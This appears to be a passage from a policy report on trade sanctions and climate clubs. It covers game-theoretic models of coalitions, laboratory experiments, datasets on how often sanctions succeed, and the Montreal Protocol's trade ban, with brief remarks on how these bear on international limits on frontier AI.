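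Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, dropped the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. They built a model of world trade with 19 economies and 18 industries. A few core countries start the club and commit to it. Members charge an agreed carbon tax, trade freely with each other, and set the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit members most. Outsiders respond with the trade taxes that serve their own interests best. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then looked for the highest carbon tax at which every country would still join.

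| Core members | Highest carbon tax with every country in the club | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 a ton | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 a ton | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a ton | 28.0% |

For comparison, a worldwide tax equal to the full damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, estimated at $156, would cut emissions by 41%. The largest core therefore achieves about two thirds of that cut. Tariffs that only taxed the carbon in imports, without penalizing countries for staying out, achieved just 3.4% of the reduction still available from full cooperation.

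In the version led by the EU and the United States, countries join in waves. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first because they trade heavily with the core. Russia follows, then Africa, then Japan and Mexico. China joins late, and Australia and India come last. Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest.

Two assumptions make this result easier to reach. First, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that leaving the club damages a country's reputation, and more so as the club grows, though they checked that no single non-core country would want to leave the final club even without that cost. Second, they require core countries to be better off than they are today, but not to lose by quitting. A real treaty has to meet that stricter condition, because governments can quit. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol and has since announced its withdrawal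 from the Paris Agreement.

### Four possible games

Both sets of simulations show who joins for particular parameter values, and Barrett and Dannenberg's smaller model shows why. In that model, the payoffs from trade with one partner, from best to worst, are *a* for imposing a tariff alone, *b* for free trade, *c* when both sides impose tariffs, and *d* when only the partner does. The symbols α, β and N have the same meanings as in the free-rider example.

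Members contribute, trade freely with each other, and put tariffs on outsiders. Suppose first that outsiders do not retaliate. If k other countries are members, a country gets

- by joining: β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)
- by staying out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk

A country that contributes loses α − β, which was 3 in the earlier example. But if it is the only member, it gains (a − b)(N − 1) by putting tariffs on all the others, and if it joins when all the others are already in, it avoids losing (b − d)(N − 1) to their tariffs. The outcome depends on whether the gain and the avoided loss are each larger than 3. The table uses 2 and 5 as example values.

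| Gain from tariffs for a sole member | Loss avoided by the last to join | Type of game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Nobody |
| 5 | 2 | Chicken | Some countries |
| 2 | 5 | Coordination | Everybody or nobody |
| 5 | 5 | Cooperation | Everybody |

In the chicken game, a country joins if few others have and stays out if many have. With these numbers and five countries, three join. In the coordination game, each country wants to do what most of the others do, so full membership and no membership are both stable. In the cooperation game, each country is better off joining whatever the others do.

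Barrett and Dannenberg point out that Nordhaus's results do not show which game his regions are playing. When every region joins, each may have had a reason to join regardless of the others, or they may have managed to coordinate. His computer search would find the full club in either case because it let groups of regions switch sides together whenever that benefited all of them, help that governments deciding separately do not have.

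Nordhaus's figures look like a cooperation game, at least for the United States. He estimates that with a 2% tariff and a carbon price of $25, it would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, far more than the $8.2 billion that membership costs it. But it is unrealistic to assume that a country could put tariffs on the whole world without other countries responding.

### What retaliation changes

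Barrett and Dannenberg then let outsiders put tariffs on members in return, which is their best response. A country now gets

- by joining: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)
- by staying out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck

A sole member would now pay for the public good alone while fighting a tariff war with everybody, so going first never pays. This rules out the chicken and cooperation games. What remains is either a prisoner's dilemma, in which linkage does not help, or a coordination game. It is a coordination game if

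(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β

The left side is the difference between free trade with every other country and a tariff war with all of them. If that is worth more than free riding, a coalition of all countries can hold together. A country still gains by joining only if the number of other members is above

(N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / (2(b − c))

This number is the tipping point, and it is always more than half of the other countries. If exactly half are members, a country faces the same number of tariff wars whether it joins or not. Trade then gives it no reason to prefer either side, but by staying out it keeps the gain from free riding.

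With five countries, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0, the tipping point is 2.5 if free trade with a partner is worth 3, so a country is better off joining once three others have joined. If free trade is worth only 1, the tipping point rises to 3.5, and a country is better off joining only once all four others have.

| Other members | Free trade worth 3: join | Free trade worth 3: stay out | Free trade worth 1: join | Free trade worth 1: stay out |
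|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

In both cases, each of the five countries is better off by 5 if all join than if none do. But a partial coalition can be worse than none. When free trade is worth 3 and three countries join, each member gets 12 and each outsider gets 14, whereas each country would get 17 without a coalition.

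A cautious government would stay out. If it thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining, it expects 3 less from joining than from staying out, whether free trade is worth 3 or 1. It prefers joining only if it thinks each of the others has at least a 62.5% chance of joining when free trade is worth 3, or at least an 87.5% chance when free trade is worth 1.

Full participation alone does not show whether a coalition would survive an exit. In the same example, when free trade is worth 3, a country that leaves the full coalition drops from 22 to 13. The other four still prefer to stay, and the country that left would gain by returning. When free trade is worth 1, a country that leaves loses only 1, and the remaining four would then each do better outside. A single exit, even one made by mistake or for domestic reasons, could therefore bring down the whole agreement.

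The coalition needed to draw a country in grows with the country's gain from free riding as a share of all the trade at stake, (α − β) divided by (b − c)(N − 1). When that share is a quarter, as it is when free trade is worth 3, a country joins only if at least 62.5% of the others are members. When it is three quarters, the threshold is 87.5%, and when it is above one, no coalition is large enough. This could be the case for AI if governments value a lead in it more than their trade.

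### Large markets and small clubs

Counting members makes sense only if countries are identical. If they differ, the value of their trade matters instead. A country that stays out faces a tariff war with the members, while joining would put it in a tariff war with the outsiders. It is better off joining if its losses from the first war would exceed its losses from the second by more than it gains from free riding. A country that sells mostly to the EU and the United States may therefore join when those two are the only members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club can grow from a small core in this way, although in Barrett and Dannenberg's example two members out of five would attract nobody.

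Other models with retaliation predict less success for small clubs. In *Boon or Bane*, Hagen and Schneider found that sanctions help a coalition grow only if it exceeds a threshold size. In a smaller coalition, retaliation does more to drive members out than the sanctions do to keep them in, and cooperation collapses. Their later summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, adds that a successful club needs both Europe and the United States, and that the damage to trade can cause large welfare losses even when the club expands. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, they also argued that threats can help stop members leaving a global club.

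This conflicts with Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's finding that the EU could start a worldwide club alone. At least part of the difference probably arises because their committed core members stay through the early rounds, when retaliation hurts them most, whereas in Hagen and Schneider's work retaliation can break up a small coalition. Whether a small group could succeed therefore depends a good deal on whether its founders would accept losses while they wait for others to join.

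A coalition can also reduce the risk of retaliation by demanding less. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, modelled a club that asks outsiders to charge only a fraction of its members' carbon price, set as high as possible without provoking a trade war. In the main estimate, the EU and the United States form the first tier, and other countries have to charge 43% of the first tier's price. World emissions cuts then reach about 32% of the efficient level. An ordinary climate club of the EU and the United States that attracted nobody else would reach only 9%, compared with 7% without any cooperation.

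Part of the improvement comes from cheap emissions cuts in countries that an ordinary small club would leave out. Members also have a reason to raise their own carbon price, because outsiders then have to raise theirs too. But Iverson's results depend on his assumption about how much pressure a target will take before it retaliates. He also acknowledges that people may see the arrangement as rich countries bullying poor ones over a problem that the rich countries largely caused.

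The coalition could also offer money. Nordhaus left payments between members out of his model because he thought they would make any club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another pair can always overturn the next agreement in the same way. More recent work, described in *climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, is more favourable to payments. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025) found that trade deals with carbon-pricing obligations could sustain a price of about $119 a ton and cut emissions by roughly half if a global climate fund redistributed the revenue. Their earlier model reached only $89 with threats alone.

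### How a minimum participation clause helps

A treaty can be written to steer countries towards the good outcome of a coordination game and away from the bad one. Barrett and Dannenberg do this in three stages. Countries first decide separately whether to sign. If the number of signatories is above the tipping point, the signatories contribute and put tariffs on countries that do not. If it is below, the treaty does not enter into force and the signatories have no obligations. Finally, the countries that did not sign decide whether to contribute.

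A government can safely sign a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have signed. If too few sign, the government loses nothing, and if enough do, every remaining country is better off joining. This removes the outcome that makes linkage dangerous, in which a few countries contribute and fight a trade war with all the rest. But if the threshold is too low, the treaty can take effect while outsiders still prefer to stay out, and if it is too high, one or two reluctant states can block it.

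The model also assumes that signatories obey a treaty once it is in force. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this a weaker assumption than Nordhaus's ban on retaliation, because it applies only to countries that chose to sign, and international law already requires states to carry out their treaties.

Governments may agree to a minimum participation clause even if they hope to free-ride. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled negotiations in which the countries choose the threshold themselves. They found that countries adopt a binding threshold, which supports a coalition of some but not all countries. So a clause may be easy to agree on and still leave a treaty well short of full participation if nothing else penalises outsiders.

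### The experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model on students at two German universities. The four main versions of the experiment each had 20 groups of five students, who stayed together for 25 rounds and earned real money. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

For the first five rounds, every group played the unlinked game, in which players received the benefits of free trade whatever they did. They then voted on whether to switch to the linked game, and voted again after every five rounds, four times in all. The linked game used the payoffs in the table above, so free trade was worth 3 in two versions and 1 in the other two.

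The versions also differed in the voting rule. Under the one-player rule, a single vote for linkage made the whole group play the linked game, but each player could still choose whether to contribute. This rule represents countries that act on their own. Under the binding-majority rule, linkage needed three votes out of five when free trade was worth 3, and four out of five when it was worth 1. Those who voted for linkage then had to contribute for all five rounds, while the others were free to choose. This rule represents a treaty with a minimum participation clause.

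When free trade was worth only 1, the rules led to very different results. The contribution figures are for the groups that chose linkage.

| Vote | One-player rule: groups that linked | Contributions | Binding majority: groups that linked | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Second | 80% | 69% | 60% | 97% |
| Third | 85% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| Fourth | 75% | 72% | 75% | 100% |

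Under the one-player rule, every group tried linkage immediately, but fewer than half coordinated. Linked groups did not earn statistically significantly more than groups that went back to the unlinked game. Under the binding rule, groups were slower to try linkage, but nearly everyone in the linked groups contributed. Those groups earned almost the maximum of 14 a round, compared with about 10 in the groups that did not link.

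When free trade was worth 3, the one-player rule did much better. Nineteen of the 20 groups tried linkage, and 15 of them coordinated well. Groups under the binding rule again reached nearly full contributions but took longer, and average earnings under the two rules did not differ significantly. The worst-off quarter of groups did better under the binding rule in both cases, so part of its value is protection against bad outcomes.

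Groups that failed to coordinate usually did not recover. In 15 of the 18 such cases across the two one-player versions, the group either kept playing the linked game badly or gave up on linkage. Groups that had not yet tried linkage under the binding rule often did so later. This suggests that, for a real coalition, an early threat with too little support could do more lasting harm than waiting. The evidence is limited, however, because each group had only four votes and its members could not talk to each other.

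Barrett and Dannenberg also ran versions that required a majority to vote for linkage but did not oblige anyone to contribute afterwards. These did no better than the one-player rule. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* that success takes both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A joint declaration by many governments that they favour sanctions would provide the majority but not the commitment.

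It is less clear why 60% of groups did not link at the first vote under the binding rule, since in theory a vote for linkage could not leave them worse off. Players' expectations may partly explain this. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same with or without linkage, while players who had tried it expected a difference. Barrett and Dannenberg note that these answers cannot show whether the expectations came before the votes.

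### What the experiment leaves out

The players were students with small sums at stake, and they were identical, so no player's market mattered more than another's. A country like the United States might be able to lead others into a coalition, or block one, in ways none of these players could.

The unlinked game also guaranteed free trade. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore avoid calling a failure to coordinate a trade war, and they say future work should examine trade wars. Groups that gave up on linkage went straight back to free trade. Governments that have spent several years raising tariffs on each other may not be able to, so the experiment probably understates the harm from failure.

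The tariffs were also automatic. Payoffs in the linked game already included the members' tariffs and the outsiders' retaliation, so no player had to decide whether to carry out a costly threat. After each round, everybody could also see who had contributed. The experiment therefore tests whether people can coordinate when threats are certain and cheating is visible, and governments face harder conditions on both counts.

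In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) put 315 students at the University of Bologna into groups of three, with a small, a medium and a large player, for 30 rounds. Most players could choose whether to punish free riders. A player who punished a free rider lost 1 point, and the free rider lost 8 points if small, 5 if medium and 2 if large. Free riders could retaliate on the same terms. In the version modelled on a climate club, players could sign a treaty that committed them to contribute if another player also signed and to punish anyone who did not contribute.

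Players cooperated more with the club than in a game with purely voluntary contributions, but they did not earn more in total. Since each extra contribution added to the group's earnings, the cost of punishing and being punished must have cancelled out the gain. Casari and Tavoni call their design a stress test, and it is harsh because a club of two in a group of three has little power over the third player when that player is large. Still, a coalition that must keep carrying out its threats can raise participation without making its members better off.

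## How often do economic sanctions and threats change what governments do?

Governments have cut off each other's trade, aid and credit over political disputes for more than a century, and several teams of researchers have counted how often this worked. Their estimates of the success rate range from 6% to 56%, depending mostly on which cases they include and how much of the outcome they attribute to the sanctions.

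An economic sanction is a restriction on economic relations with a country, meant to make its government change a policy. If the policy concerns something other than trade, such as a war or the treatment of prisoners, the sanction is a form of coercive linkage.

### Why the success rates differ

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts 70 of 204 observations, or 34%, as successes. The observations come from 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, some of which had several goals or phases. The book gives each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts it as a success if the two multiply to 9 or more. A country that got everything it wanted (4) with little help from its sanctions (2) scores 8, which is a failure. Partly achieving a goal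 (3) with a substantial contribution from sanctions (3) is a success. The scores draw on earlier scholars' accounts of each episode and involve a good deal of judgment.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes in the 1990 edition of the same study, which covered 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand, sanctions or a threat of sanctions had come first, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five passed. He attributed 18 to force, meaning conquest, military threats, or foreign-backed coups and assassinations. In 8 the target had made no meaningful concession, 6 were commercial disputes, and the evidence on 3 was inconclusive. He also removed 30 entries from the full list as duplicates, trade disputes or wartime measures, which left 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

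The Suez crisis counts as a success in one study and a failure in the other. British and French troops invaded Egypt on November 5, 1956. The next day, the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil, and Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire. In early December, they agreed to withdraw all their forces. The 1990 edition credits American economic pressure. Pape credits the Soviet Union, which had hinted at a rocket attack on Britain on the day of the invasion. In a secret telegram to President Eisenhower on November 7, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, attributed his decision to the danger of a major war and did not mention economic pressure. The economic explanation relies heavily on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then the British finance minister, who wrote that Britain had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week, but Treasury records show a loss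 of $85 million.

Pape's own evidence on Suez is less one-sided than his verdict. Eden told the French prime minister that he could not go on without the United States, and later in November Washington blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund (IMF) money to speed up the withdrawal from Egypt. Pape sets the IMF episode aside because the main crisis was over, but the troops were still in Egypt. American economic pressure probably contributed something to the outcome, but it probably was not the best single explanation for the ceasefire. Suez therefore counts as a success if the pressure only has to contribute to the outcome, but not if it has to be the best explanation.

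According to the journal's introduction to the follow-up paper *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, Kimberly Ann Elliott replied that the original team had studied whether sanctions contributed to outcomes, not whether they caused them. Both rules are biased when governments use sanctions and force together, as they often do. Pape's rule usually credits force when a military threat came shortly before the concession, and the scoring system can credit sanctions for an outcome that force would have produced anyway.

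Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, built a larger dataset, TIES, from news archives and reference works. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes, since the threatener usually concedes something too, and on how one treats the 388 cases that were still open or had no known outcome.

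| Study | Period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1945–2005 | Target gave in, partly or fully | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of those with known outcomes |
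| Morgan and colleagues | 1945–2005 | Target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with known outcomes |

Almost half of the TIES cases (672) are purely trade disputes. A country that threatens a tariff to get a tariff removed is not linking two issues, so these rates may be a poor guide to threats over security or AI.

The most recent large collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, including the recent sanctions on Russia (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*). It leaves out threats that governments did not carry out. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020) introduced the first version in *The global sanctions data base* and found that the success rate rose until 1995 and fell afterwards, even as governments used sanctions more often.

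### Threats that nobody carries out

Studies that count only imposed sanctions miss the threats that worked without them. Suppose governments make 100 threats, and 40 targets give in immediately. In the other 60 cases, the governments back down 20 times and impose sanctions 40 times, and 10 of those sanctions work. The success rate for imposed sanctions is 25%, although half of the threats eventually got results.

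Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. If a target can see that sanctions would hurt it more than giving in, it should give in before they start. If both sides can see that the target will hold out, the threatener has little reason to impose them. His statistical analysis of disputes over economic and regulatory goals strongly supports this. In the data that most earlier work relied on, only 4.4% of the observations were threats that were never carried out.

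In the TIES data, threats alone worked somewhere between 19% and 46% of the time, if negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures. Of the 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions. That is 46% of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, compared with 37% for imposed sanctions. The 46% is an upper bound because some of the 845 imposed sanctions also followed a threat that had failed. If all of them did, only 262 of 1,412 threats worked on their own, or 19%.

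Morgan and colleagues probably missed some successful threats. They found their cases through published reports, so a private warning that worked may have left no trace. They also leave out countries that have always obeyed a standing law, such as an American law that penalizes support for terrorism. Most of those countries never intended to break the law, so counting them all as successes would make threats look far too effective. But a few may have obeyed because of the penalty, and nobody can tell which.

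Weak threats can also be missing from the record, because a government that expects a refusal may not make the threat. This raises the measured success rate, so a new and more ambitious threat, such as a trade penalty over frontier AI, could easily do worse than the average. On the other hand, governments sometimes impose sanctions without expecting much from them. For example, Hufbauer and colleagues say that American sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 mainly expressed disapproval. Such cases lower the measured success rate without showing that a serious attempt would have failed.

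### Do allies concede more than rivals?

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that governments use sanctions most readily against the countries least likely to give in, because both sides think about future disputes as well as the current one. He explains in a chapter summary that, in his model, governments that expect frequent conflict care more about how a concession divides power between them and about their reputation for toughness.

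Suppose a target would lose 4 units by giving in and 6 under sanctions. An ally that expects few further disputes gives in. A rival also has to consider that the threatener could use its gains in the next dispute and might make more demands after learning that pressure works. If those dangers add 3 units to the rival's loss from giving in, the total is 7, which is more than it would lose under sanctions, so it refuses.

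The threatener also weighs sanctions differently against allies and rivals. Suppose it would lose 2 by imposing them. Against an ally, it ends up worse off if sanctions produce no concession. But a threatener that expects to clash with a rival again may count half of the rival's loss as its own gain. The rival's loss of 6 is then worth 3 to the threatener, so sanctions leave it better off even if the rival concedes nothing. We should therefore expect governments to sanction rivals often and allies rarely, but to win larger concessions from the allies they do sanction.

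The later edition of the Hufbauer data broadly fits the prediction about concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 46% of observations where the two countries had been on cordial terms, 33% where relations had been neutral, and 19% where they had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or a threat of it. For modest demands, however, neutral targets gave in more often than friendly ones (68% against 50%), while hostile targets gave in only 13% of the time. This suggests that hostility lowers the chance of concessions more than friendship raises it.

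This is not an independent test, because Drezner's early work used a previous edition of the same dataset. The pattern could also have other explanations. Friends tend to trade more and receive more aid, so they have more to lose, and they are less likely to find another power willing to help them resist. When Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for other factors, prior relations had only a modest effect.

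The TIES data give less support to the idea that governments rarely threaten their friends. The most frequent targets are the United States, Japan and South Korea, in that order, ahead of China. Trade disputes probably explain much of this, since countries that trade a lot have more to disagree about. But the United States also made 71 threats between 2000 and 2005 to get members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution.

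If Drezner is right, an American threat over chip exports should work better on the Netherlands than on China. A Chinese government that expected decades of rivalry would have to assume that a limit on its AI would also hurt it in every later dispute.

### Demands, costs, dependence and time

According to Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeed when the target thinks it would lose more by defying them than by complying, so the size of the demand matters a great deal. Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner. They succeeded about 30% of the time when they aimed to change a government, weaken a military or bring about another major policy change, and 21% of the time when they aimed to stop a small military adventure.

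Three of the five successes that Pape accepts were over trivial issues. Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, the Soviet Union released six British nationals it had accused of spying, and El Salvador agreed not to free three people who had murdered Americans. A binding limit on a country's most capable AI systems would be a major demand, so the lower success rates are more relevant.

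The evidence on whether costlier sanctions succeed more often is more disputed. Excluding Iraq, whose losses were exceptionally large, Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failures. For sanctions seeking major policy changes, the averages were 5.5% and 0.7%. Pape, however, found no statistically significant relationship between cost and success. Sanctions that removed 48% of Iraq's national income for more than five years did not make its government give in.

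But Pape's test covers so few successes that it could easily miss a real effect. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested many combinations of variables in the TIES data, analysing threats and imposed sanctions separately. Severe costs to the target were consistently associated with success at both stages. Iraq is therefore better evidence that a government can refuse to comply despite almost any economic cost when its survival is at stake than that costs do not matter.

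A target's dependence on trade with the threatener is a weak predictor of whether sanctions or threats succeed. The threatener accounted for 33% of the target's trade on average in successful cases and 29% in failures, and the difference was rarely significant once Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for other factors. One reason may be that trade shares do not measure how easily a target can replace what it loses. For example, unilateral sanctions on oil exporters have had little effect because the exporters can sell to other buyers. A country that bought only a small share of its imports from the threatener, but could not get those goods elsewhere, would be much more exposed.

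Nearly all of this evidence comes from large countries putting pressure on small ones. In the median case, the sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times larger than the target's. Hufbauer and colleagues found that success was about as common when the ratio was 10 or less, but the United States and China are much closer in size than 10 to 1. Sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47%) than against autocracies (28%).

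Successful sanctions lasted an average of 4.4 years and failures 8.4 years. Governments lift sanctions that have worked and often keep those that have not, so this difference does not show that pressure weakens with time. Time probably does help the target, though, because it can find other suppliers and allies. Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and under six years otherwise. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing strong sanctions all at once instead of increasing them gradually. That is difficult for a coalition, whose members need time to agree.

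### How coalitions of threateners hold together

A country that joins sanctions loses sales, and countries that stay out can take them over, so the threatening side also has a free-rider problem. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a leading study of the subject, argues that other countries join when they believe the leading country is committed. The leading country can show commitment by accepting visible costs itself or by working through an international institution, where abandoning the sanctions would damage its credibility on other matters.

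*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) examines why earlier studies found that sanctions were less successful when more countries cooperated on them. It concludes that the main problem comes after countries have agreed, when some quietly resume trade, which is more likely without the support of an international organization. A target that expects the coalition to weaken may hold out longer than it would against one determined country.

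Larger coalitions also take longer to agree and may have to weaken the sanctions to satisfy reluctant members. Hufbauer and colleagues found the same average level of international cooperation in successful and failed cases, 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When the sanctions sought major policy changes, however, cooperation averaged 2.5 in successes and 1.8 in failures. For modest demands, it was slightly lower in successes than in failures. Governments tend to recruit partners when they expect strong resistance, which makes coalitions look less effective than they are.

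The newer data favour coalitions more clearly. Morgan and colleagues found that the target conceded in 51% of multilateral cases with known outcomes and 31% of unilateral ones. Bapat and colleagues found that two factors, severe costs and the involvement of an international institution, were consistently associated with success for both threats and sanctions. This comparison may have the opposite bias and make coalitions look more effective than they are, because countries may find it easier to unite behind demands that many governments already consider reasonable, and the target may find those demands easier to accept.

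The United States has sometimes tried to force allies to join its sanctions rather than persuade them. A 1996 law threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but the United States waived the penalties for European firms, so Iran kept its access to Western capital and technology. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that American attempts to coerce allies into such sanctions have been very costly and have never been effective. That is hard to reconcile with Drezner's argument that allies concede more, although the threat over Iran may have lacked credibility because the United States did not want a serious dispute with Europe. The MATCH Act would also put pressure on allies through their companies.

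### What happens after the target gives in

In TIES, a case ends on the day the target changes its behaviour to the threatener's satisfaction, or when the threatener lifts the sanctions or gives up. If a threat goes unmentioned in the news for a year, the researchers close the case, and any later threat starts a new one. Hufbauer and colleagues treat an episode as over once either side significantly changes its policy. Both sets of rules suit a study of whether pressure produces concessions, but neither requires checking whether a concession lasted.

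Some concessions did not last. In the 1960s, the United States used its aid to press Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to tone down his attacks on it. He did so briefly, then resumed them more fiercely than before. The 1990 edition of Hufbauer's study counted the episode as a success, but Pape counted it as a failure.

The data also use the same outcome code for a target that has changed its mind and one that is hedging. Researchers cannot tell from a success score whether the target would have kept complying after the threat ended, especially when the law behind the threat stays in force.

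Suriname shows how much the choice of end date can affect whether sanctions count as a success. The Netherlands and the United States suspended aid in December 1982 and later demanded a return to democracy. The military ruler, Desi Bouterse, allowed elections in November 1987, and the Dutch agreed to restore aid the following March. Hufbauer and colleagues treat the Dutch aid cutoff as lasting from 1982 to 1988 and say it contributed substantially to the result, though Pape credits a rebel army backed by the Netherlands and France. In December 1990, after that end date, Bouterse dissolved the elected government.

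## Do treaties that contain trade provisions last longer and win more compliance?

Researchers who count sanctions cases mostly stop following each one once the target gives in. Treaties with trade penalties are better evidence on whether compliance lasts, because some of them are decades old. But governments may put penalties only into the agreements they care about most, so a treaty's long life may owe little to its penalties. The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty with trade penalties, and several things besides its trade ban could explain its success.

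### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The original 1987 Protocol required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments later brought the deadlines forward, requiring rich countries to end almost all production and consumption by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten extra years.

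The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of CFCs and related chemicals, had ratified it. That year the United States used about 364,000 tons, weighted by damage to ozone, and the European Community used 343,000. China used 47,000 and India 2,400. The Protocol could therefore start without the developing countries, but it needed at least one of the two largest users. It entered into force in 1989.

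The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the protocol's ban on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to stop importing certain products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that had not ratified a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covered. Countries outside the treaty were exempt from the ban if they could show that they were meeting the treaty's limits.

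A country that stayed out therefore lost its foreign supply of CFCs almost at once, while a member could give them up gradually. Exporters in member countries also had a reason to get their customers' countries to join, because from 1993 sales to non-members counted toward the exporting country's own consumption limit.

Negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993, the treaty's technical panel advised against it because traces of the chemicals were expensive to detect in some products and undetectable in others, and the members dropped the idea. A ban on goods or services made with an unsafe AI system would face a similar problem, because the finished product may show no sign of how it was made.

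### Who joined, and when

The trade ban did not bring in the developing countries by itself. The OECD notes that, apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, even though they would have had ten extra years to comply. India and China, with almost 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they received enough money. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million for India and China, and received more than $1 billion for the following six years.

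Membership then rose quickly. By 1997, the Protocol had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people combined. The OECD concludes that the Fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that the trade ban then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country.

This fits the coordination game, in which each country that joins raises the cost of staying out for the others. Barrett and Dannenberg think the treaty's entry threshold was designed around the tipping point. If so, it was the tipping point only for rich countries, since most developing countries still preferred to stay out in 1989, when the treaty was already in force.

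South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the clearest case of a country joining under economic pressure. Its own factories supplied 36% of the controlled chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Its early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than what it expected from the Fund. But in 1989 it exported $13.5 billion of electronics, and it risked losing access to its main markets in the United States and Europe.

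The ban that would have hit electronics hardest was the one on products made with CFCs, and members gave it up the year after South Korea joined. The threat may have worked because nobody yet knew that the ban was impractical. A country joining today would probably first ask whether customs officers could detect a violation.

In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, the economist Ulrich Wagner (2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to test whether governments influenced each other's decisions. Two countries might ratify close together because one responded to the other, or because ratifying became more attractive to both for separate reasons. To distinguish these explanations, Wagner modelled governments that decide in every period whether to join, while the benefit of membership rises over time. In the model, ratifications speed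 up if one country's membership makes joining more attractive to the others, and slow down if it gives them more to free-ride on.

Wagner found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, an effect Barrett and Dannenberg attribute to the trade ban. The Fund's contribution is harder to rule out, because its creation raised the benefit of joining for many countries at about the same time. Later work on other treaties also suggests that the order of joining matters. *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023) emphasises early ratification by key players. It also finds that regional agreements can achieve higher participation than global ones.

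### Would it have worked without the ban?

One rival explanation is that rich countries had little temptation to free-ride. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in aerosols before any treaty required it. Researchers from Dutch and American institutes later estimated that skin cancer would have quadrupled by 2100 with no restrictions and doubled under the original Protocol, and that the 1992 amendments would limit the peak increase to about 10%. A large country facing such losses might have cut its CFC use whatever the others did. In the terms of the free-rider example, its β was high compared with its α.

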